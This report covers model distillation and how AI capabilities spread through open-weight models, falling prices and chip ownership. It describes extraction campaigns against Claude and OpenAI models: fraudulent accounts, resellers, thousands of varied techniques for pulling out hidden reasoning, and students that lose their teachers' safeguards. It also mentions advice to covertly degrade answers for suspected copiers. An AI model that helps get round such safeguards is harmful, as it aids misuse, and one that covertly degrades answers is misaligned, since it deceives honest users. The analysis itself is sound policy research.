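| Running the teacher on the student's text | 2 × 10^21 |
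| Training the teacher | 1.2 × 10^22 |

The student's own training is only 4 per cent of the total cost. If the developer stores the teacher's probabilities and trains 100 students on them, the total cost per student falls by a factor of about 20. This economy of scale favours whoever owns a good teacher and has many uses for it. A rival that gets the teacher's answers without paying for the teacher's training receives the same benefit.

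Busbridge and colleagues trained student models on web text using the teacher's full token probabilities, so their thresholds do not apply directly to students like those distilled from R1, which learn from written solutions.

### Style, knowledge and reasoning

Early attempts to copy commercial models were less successful than they looked. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on conversations with ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70 per cent of these models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But the models improved little or not at all on tests of factual knowledge and other tasks that the conversations barely covered. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, which misled the raters. Imitation worked better on a narrow task when the examples covered it.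 Starting from a better base model helped more than adding conversations.

Training on a reasoning model's answers can work better because they can include each step of the work. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on only 1,000 problems with reasoning from Google's Gemini. It then solved 15 of the 30 competition problems in AIME 2024, up from 8. A thousand examples cannot teach a model much mathematics, so the Qwen model probably gained most of the knowledge it needed in pre-training and learned from Gemini's examples to spend longer on each problem. Someone still had to pay for that pre-training. For the models trained on R1's answers, Alibaba and Meta had paid for it and then given the weights away.

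Distillation also seems to work for agents. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real problems in software projects, a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent, and one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8 per cent. These are Anthropic's figures, reported by 许 in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that OpenAI found a similar advantage for exact reasoning in coding and defensive security.

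The benefits may extend beyond the copied tasks. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes research in which students became more capable in biology and cybersecurity even when the teacher's answers contained little about either. This finding can be reconciled with the 2023 study if general reasoning carries over to new subjects but facts do not. Anthropic wants governments to act against distillation, so independent tests of the report's claim would be valuable.

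A student model does not automatically inherit its teacher's safeguards. R1 went through a round of safety training on 106,000 prompts, but *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* found no record of such training for its students. A student can learn to refuse dangerous requests by training on examples of its teacher's refusals, but a developer that collects only useful answers will leave those examples out. Busbridge and colleagues also warn that a student can inherit its teacher's biases even when its own training text has none.

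### The dispute over unauthorised copying

Soon after R1's release, OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had trained on its models' output. In the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers denied deliberately training R1 on reasoning from OpenAI's models, but said the web pages they used for pre-training contained many answers generated by those models. According to the law and policy journal Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect answers systematically.

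The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers. MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. The September threat report added more companies and much larger numbers.

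| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu, also called Z.AI | – | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

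Training the models distilled from R1 took 800,000 examples. DeepSeek's February figure is less than a fifth of that number, while Alibaba's is almost 190 times that number. Even Alibaba's exchanges would be cheap compared with training a frontier model. If each one produced 2,000 tokens at $25 per million, they would cost about $7.5 million in total, whereas training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million.

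Besides collecting Claude's answers, DeepSeek asked it to grade other models' work, and Alibaba used it to help build its own training systems. Anthropic also reported that Moonshot had secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, shown the customers Claude's replies as if they came from its own Kimi model, and kept at least some of the replies for training.

None of the three accused companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the February accusations. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of distilling Claude through 28.8 million exchanges over about six weeks, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The newspaper quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the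 accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Anthropic later accused SenseTime of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude.

Outsiders cannot check the account data behind Anthropic's accusations, but Anthropic is not the only source. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents that show increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies and called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development.

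That goes further than the evidence. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but both were released later that year, well after R1. Kyle Chan, who gave written testimony to the House committee, agreed that the copying was serious but said it could improve models only by a limited amount. He pointed to genuine innovations that Chinese developers had published and American researchers had recognised.

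Distillation is not illegal in itself, Reuters notes, but using stolen payment cards to open accounts is. The US State Department has told its diplomats to draw attention to the copying, according to a Reuters report cited by Fudan University. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put the companies on its trade blacklist or issued a comprehensive policy on distillation. Its main step since then is a rule, in force since 19 November, that requires a licence before data centres outside China can give Chinese companies large amounts of advanced American computing power. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China had already threatened countermeasures in September if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

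### Defences and what they cost ordinary users

Developers check who their customers are, hide their models' reasoning, and limit what customers can do. Anthropic looks for groups of accounts that behave alike, asks suspicious users to prove their identity, and shows summaries in place of Claude's full reasoning. It estimated in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new measures had cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54 per cent of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent with GPT-6.2 Astra.

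Even these large reductions could leave enough exchanges to train a model. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges fell by 99 per cent, 1.5 million would remain, nearly twice as many examples as the models trained on R1's answers needed. Copiers also adapt, as one company did when it tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and then used the successful ones on a larger scale. Others buy conversations from resellers, which a model's owner can hardly prevent.

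Copiers blocked by one developer can also turn to another. Anthropic found that the safeguards on its Fable model led Zhipu to give up on copying the model's cybersecurity skills and turn to an older Claude model and a competitor's best model. Copiers pay for what they use, so refusing them also means losing revenue. Anthropic says it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, and a developer with weaker defences could earn that revenue instead.

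Ordinary users bear some of the burden. Anthropic's filter wrongly blocks fewer than one in 1,000 requests, but a business that sends a million requests a day could still lose up to 1,000. 许 reports that customers have also had to pay for blocked requests since 24 September. Some developers have to rewrite software that edits earlier parts of a conversation.

Hidden reasoning makes AI agents harder to supervise. O'Shei objects that users pay for this reasoning and need it to notice when an agent is going wrong, ideally before it does something destructive. As another defence, the NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to "subtly alter responses" for suspected copiers. This could harm honest customers more, because a researcher whose requests looked suspicious might get worse answers without ever finding out.

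### Dependence on the teacher

To keep improving a student model through distillation, its developer needs continued access to a better model. Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The new chip rule could delay the model further. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computing power abroad. So although distillation reduces the compute a follower needs, staying near the frontier still takes a lot of it.

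Z.AI could also make progress without a teacher. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, an improved version of a model it already had, and said that a new design let it match models about three times as large. A company that can only imitate cannot go much further than the model it copies, but one with its own researchers and chips can use distillation as a starting point and then improve the student by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In mathematics and programming, such a student could eventually overtake its teacher.

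Developers who train a model on another model's answers depend less on that model's owner if its weights are open. DeepSeek published R1's weights under a licence that allows anyone to train other models on its output. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' answers to build competing models. A start-up that respects those terms therefore has to train on the answers of the best open-weight model, which may itself have been trained on a closed model's answers.

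A rival can start copying a model only once it has access to it. If a company uses a new model internally for six months, and a rival then needs three months to collect its answers and train a student model on them, the rival is at least nine months behind. If the company never releases the model, the rival cannot copy it without stealing the weights or the answers. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which was available to the general public.

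The threat of copying gives developers a reason to withhold more models. If rivals can train on a new model's answers within months of its release, the owner may earn more by keeping the model for its own products and research. Customers who never tried to copy it would then lose access too.

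## How fast open-weight models and falling prices spread capabilities

Capabilities also spread without any copying, because it keeps getting cheaper to train a model to a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses this example to introduce a theory of who gains from such savings.

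### The access effect and the performance effect

In this theory, cheaper training has two effects. The access effect is that more actors can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that each actor gets better performance for the same budget, which lets the largest investors reach levels that nobody has reached yet.

Pilz and colleagues write performance as p = f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the money spent on compute, f_h converts money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips raise f_h and better algorithms raise f_a.

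Suppose a company spends $1 billion on each model, a smaller firm $10 million and a research group $10,000. A new capability takes as much effective compute as $1 billion buys today. Each year a dollar buys 3.92 times as much effective compute as the year before, the rate in the convergence models discussed earlier.

| Years from now | Cost of the capability | Who can afford to train it | Effective compute that $1 billion buys |
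|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | The company | Today's amount |
| 3.4 | $10 million | The company and the smaller firm | 100 times as much |
| 8.4 | $10,000 | All three | 100,000 times as much |

The company has 100 times the smaller firm's compute in every row, so it reaches the next capability first. Pilz and colleagues expect it to have little or no competition in each new capability until others can afford to train a model that has it. Its lead shrinks only where better performance stops being useful. For example, software has read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s.

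The example assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone knows the same methods and that each actor trains its own models. In practice, leading companies raise their spending and keep methods secret, so the research group might have to wait longer than 8.4 years. But if another developer publishes the weights of a model with the same capability, the group can use that model instead of training its own, and the wait may be only a few months.

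### How far behind open-weight models are

The best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts it 93 days behind the closed models, based on when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months.

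These estimates differ partly because the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. If the next such model took four months to arrive, the lag would reach about six months before it shrank again. Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging the lag over every day in the period it studies.

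The definition of catching up affects the estimated lag even more. Epoch AI's scores are uncertain, so it counts an open-weight model as level with an earlier closed model unless the closed one is clearly better. If the open-weight model must score higher, the average lag rises from four months to six. The average gap in scores was eight points, and Epoch AI has found that the best score rises by about 14 points a year. At that rate, an eight-point rise takes nearly seven months, which is closer to the six-month estimate.

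Mozilla's estimate comes from trends fitted to METR's time horizons, the length of task a model completes with 50% success. The horizon doubled every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up with closed ones in about 11 months.

A similar extrapolation has already failed. In mid-2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) fitted a straight line to the lag on one index and projected that it would reach zero around that date. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. The post had warned that a single index might not give the whole picture.

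A straight line may fit the lag between open-weight and closed models badly, because the lag moves in cycles. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), a closed developer makes an advance, such as the first reasoning models in 2024, and stays ahead until others work out the method, often with help from distillation. The paper reports that open-weight developers match the first closed model of each new kind in half the time they needed for the previous kind. They took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model. With agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six.

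Six months is well over half of 8.5, and three cycles are too few to establish a trend. A model that matches the first of a new kind also usually trails the best one, because the leaders have released better models by then. Other evidence shows no steady convergence. According to Stanford HAI (2026), the gap briefly closed in 2024 and reopened in 2025. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months from January 2023 to October 2025, slightly shorter than in early 2026.

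The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months in a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

### A constant lag and a growing gap

Even if the lag stays the same length, the difference in what the models can do may keep growing. Suppose that the leading models have a time horizon of H, which doubles every d months, and that open-weight models follow the same path ℓ months later. After t months, the gap between their horizons is:

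H × 2^(t/d) × (1 − 2^(−ℓ/d))

If open-weight models lag the leaders by 4.4 months, Mozilla's figure, and the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, the leaders can always handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can. The table starts from a task length of 12 hours, Mozilla's figure for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Years from start | Leading closed models | Open-weight models | Gap |
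|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 hours | 6.9 hours | 5.1 hours |
| 1 | 54 hours | 31 hours | 23 hours |
| 2 | 247 hours | 142 hours | 105 hours |
| 3 | 1,121 hours | 644 hours | 477 hours |

After three years, the gap is about 12 working weeks. To keep the gap at five hours, open-weight developers would have to cut their lag to about one day. Faster progress would also increase the ratio. If the horizon doubled every two months, a lag of 4.4 months would let the leaders handle tasks 4.6 times as long.

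Whether this gap matters depends on the tasks. After one year, a firm whose longest jobs take 40 hours could still use the leading models' ability to handle longer tasks, but after two years both kinds of model could handle tasks much longer than the firm needs. A laboratory that wants AI to carry out research projects lasting several months would still notice the full difference.

### How fast prices fall

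Small actors also gain access when closed models get cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could answer 75 per cent of the questions in a graduate-level science test at about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well at $0.0004 per question. If costs keep falling 13-fold a year, a task that costs $10,000 today would cost about $770 in a year and $59 in two.

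Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new. They initially fall 75-fold a year, but two years later they fall only 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors arrive.

Prices have fallen much more slowly by other measures. Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) found that the price of AI output of a given quality fell by about half each year, and that the price of a completed task had stopped falling. Reasoning models cost less per token than before but use many more tokens, so switching to one may not save a customer money. Zhu's estimates also depend heavily on which benchmarks are included. Leaving out those that showed signs of having leaked into training data changed the yearly rate by about two-thirds.

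*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a fixed score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, while the price of running frontier models rises 3- to 18-fold. It therefore becomes easier each year for a small organisation to afford a given level of performance, but harder to afford the newest models.

Falling prices do not necessarily help open-weight developers. In the science example, for example, both models belong to OpenAI. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, concludes that open models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to, because those companies keep cutting the cost of any given level of performance. Their customers pay less but still depend on them for access. Open weights don't guarantee low prices either. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla records as the first increase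 in the list price of an open model.

### One copy and a million copies

Running an open-weight model still takes hardware, even when the weights are free. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, storing its weights takes 11 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each. Smaller models need less hardware but perform worse. Mozilla reports that the best open-weight model that fits on one server scores ten points below the leader on an Artificial Analysis index, and the best one that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the best models that could run on a home computer's graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier.

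Someone who needs only a few copies of an open-weight model can rent them from a hosting company, but running a million copies takes an enormous number of chips, and a few companies own most AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, equivalent to around five million H100s.

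Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent. This figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing power they rent abroad, but Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could supply the millions of chips needed to come close to the American companies.

The companies that use the chips often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used for research, training and customers in December 2025.

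| Developer | Computing power, in H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI alone probably used more computing power than all Chinese companies owned. Still, the five developers together used less than half of the world's supply, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That leaves plenty of chips for running open-weight models, but that surplus may not last. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20 per cent of the world's computing power and expanded theirs a third faster than the world as a whole, they would use about 80 per cent within five years. Epoch AI thinks their demand is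 the most likely reason chip rental prices had risen by about 30 per cent by May 2026. Such increases make open-weight models more expensive to run.

A good cheap model can even make the distribution of chips more important, because each chip then does more work. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. If these agents were divided the way chips were at the end of 2025, Google would have about 500 million and all Chinese companies together about 100 million, even if everyone used the same open-weight model.

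### Unreleased models and flattering benchmarks

Raschka's comparison counts from the day a closed model became public, but its developer could use it earlier. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They estimate that about 114 days passed between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Fable. If Fable 5.1 had a similar delay, Moonshot published a model of that level about 178 days after Anthropic first had one, not 64. Moonshot must also have had Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing it, so the true gap between the companies depends on both delays.

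Employees told Mills (2026) that the strongest internal models might be too powerful ever to release. Her Axios article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources. Rivals cannot download, rent or distil an unreleased model, and no public comparison includes it. However, a company that struggles to control a model may also be unable to use it fully.

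Benchmarks can also overstate the capabilities of open-weight models. Epoch AI notes that these models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3 may score higher on the tests they selected. On a test of professional work that Mozilla cites, Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 points on a chess-style rating, meaning it would win about 63 per cent of direct comparisons.

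### The companies that publish the weights

Small actors who rely on open-weight models depend on the few companies that can afford to train them. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights. Chinese developers built seven of the eight, according to Mozilla.

These developers have far less compute than the American leaders, but they are not small. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5, about an eleventh of Epoch AI's speculative figure for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only two points lower on Epoch AI's index. Even so, few organisations could pay for an eleventh of GPT-5's training.

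American companies have recently begun to offer more alternatives to Chinese open-weight models. Lambert wrote in October that, without new models from Meta and the start-up Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December. Two days later, Ergo was the best American open-weight model on Raschka's measure, 177 days behind the frontier. Users who could not or would not use Chinese models were therefore about three months further behind the frontier than those who could.

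Any of these companies can stop publishing weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alibaba kept the weights of its new flagship private in November. A Korean summary of the launch, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), adds that the previous Max model, from August, was the first in that series with open weights, so Alibaba was returning to its earlier practice. It still plans to publish smaller Qwen4 models. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reports Alibaba's claim that Qwen4-Max beat both Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding benchmarks, so publishing its weights might have made it the best open-weight coding model.

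Licences can also limit what users do with published weights. Under Meta's terms for Muse Spark Open, as Lambert describes them, companies that take in more than $20 million a month need a separate agreement to use the model in their products. The restrictions also cover the model's output, so it isn't clear whether others may train on it. Lambert expects many users to ignore these terms and Meta to enforce them only in egregious cases.

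Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, but old models soon fall behind. If every open-weight developer had stopped releasing models on 3 December, their lag behind closed models would grow from 93 days to 458 within a year. On Mozilla's trend for closed models, the leading models could then handle tasks almost seven times as long. This would happen only if all the developers stopped, because a single company that keeps publishing good models can supply everyone else.

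### Whether a few months are enough

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that small leads make it hard for a company to keep a market advantage unless its models keep improving. The falling price of older capabilities supports this argument. Customers can also switch providers quickly. In August 2026, DeepSeek overtook Google in requests received through OpenRouter, where Google had led for 51 weeks.

But one leading company has grown very fast even with open-weight models close behind. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when open-weight models were on average about four months behind. Many customers evidently paid for the newest models even though cheaper ones were only slightly less advanced.

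A developer can use that revenue to turn a short lead in software into a longer one in hardware. Anthropic's compute and other infrastructure cost almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Even if a rival can download an open-weight model in an afternoon, it needs years to build data centres on that scale.

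The leaders can also renew their advantage before others catch up. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic together have released a new model every 51 days on average since the start of the agent era. A customer who always wants the best model may therefore never have a reason to switch to an open-weight one, even if an open-weight model matches each closed one within three months. Pilz and colleagues add that a company can use its early lead to build its model into products that customers already rely on, and keep those customers after rivals have matched the model.

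A lag of only three months therefore protects customers well against high prices for routine work, since they can wait or switch, but it offers little protection where the leader can do something irreversible in that time, such as breaking into a rival's networks. If automated research greatly speeds up progress, the leader could also build a much larger lead within three months.

A longer lag extends the "governance window" before dangerous capabilities become common. Pilz and colleagues proposed using stronger models to repair software during this window, as Anthropic later did in Project Glasswing. This works less well in biology, where even a very capable model may not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one. Pilz and colleagues want governments to identify such cases early and, if necessary, restrict the spread of the models involved. If open-weight models with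 the same capability appear after three months, governments have only three months to act.
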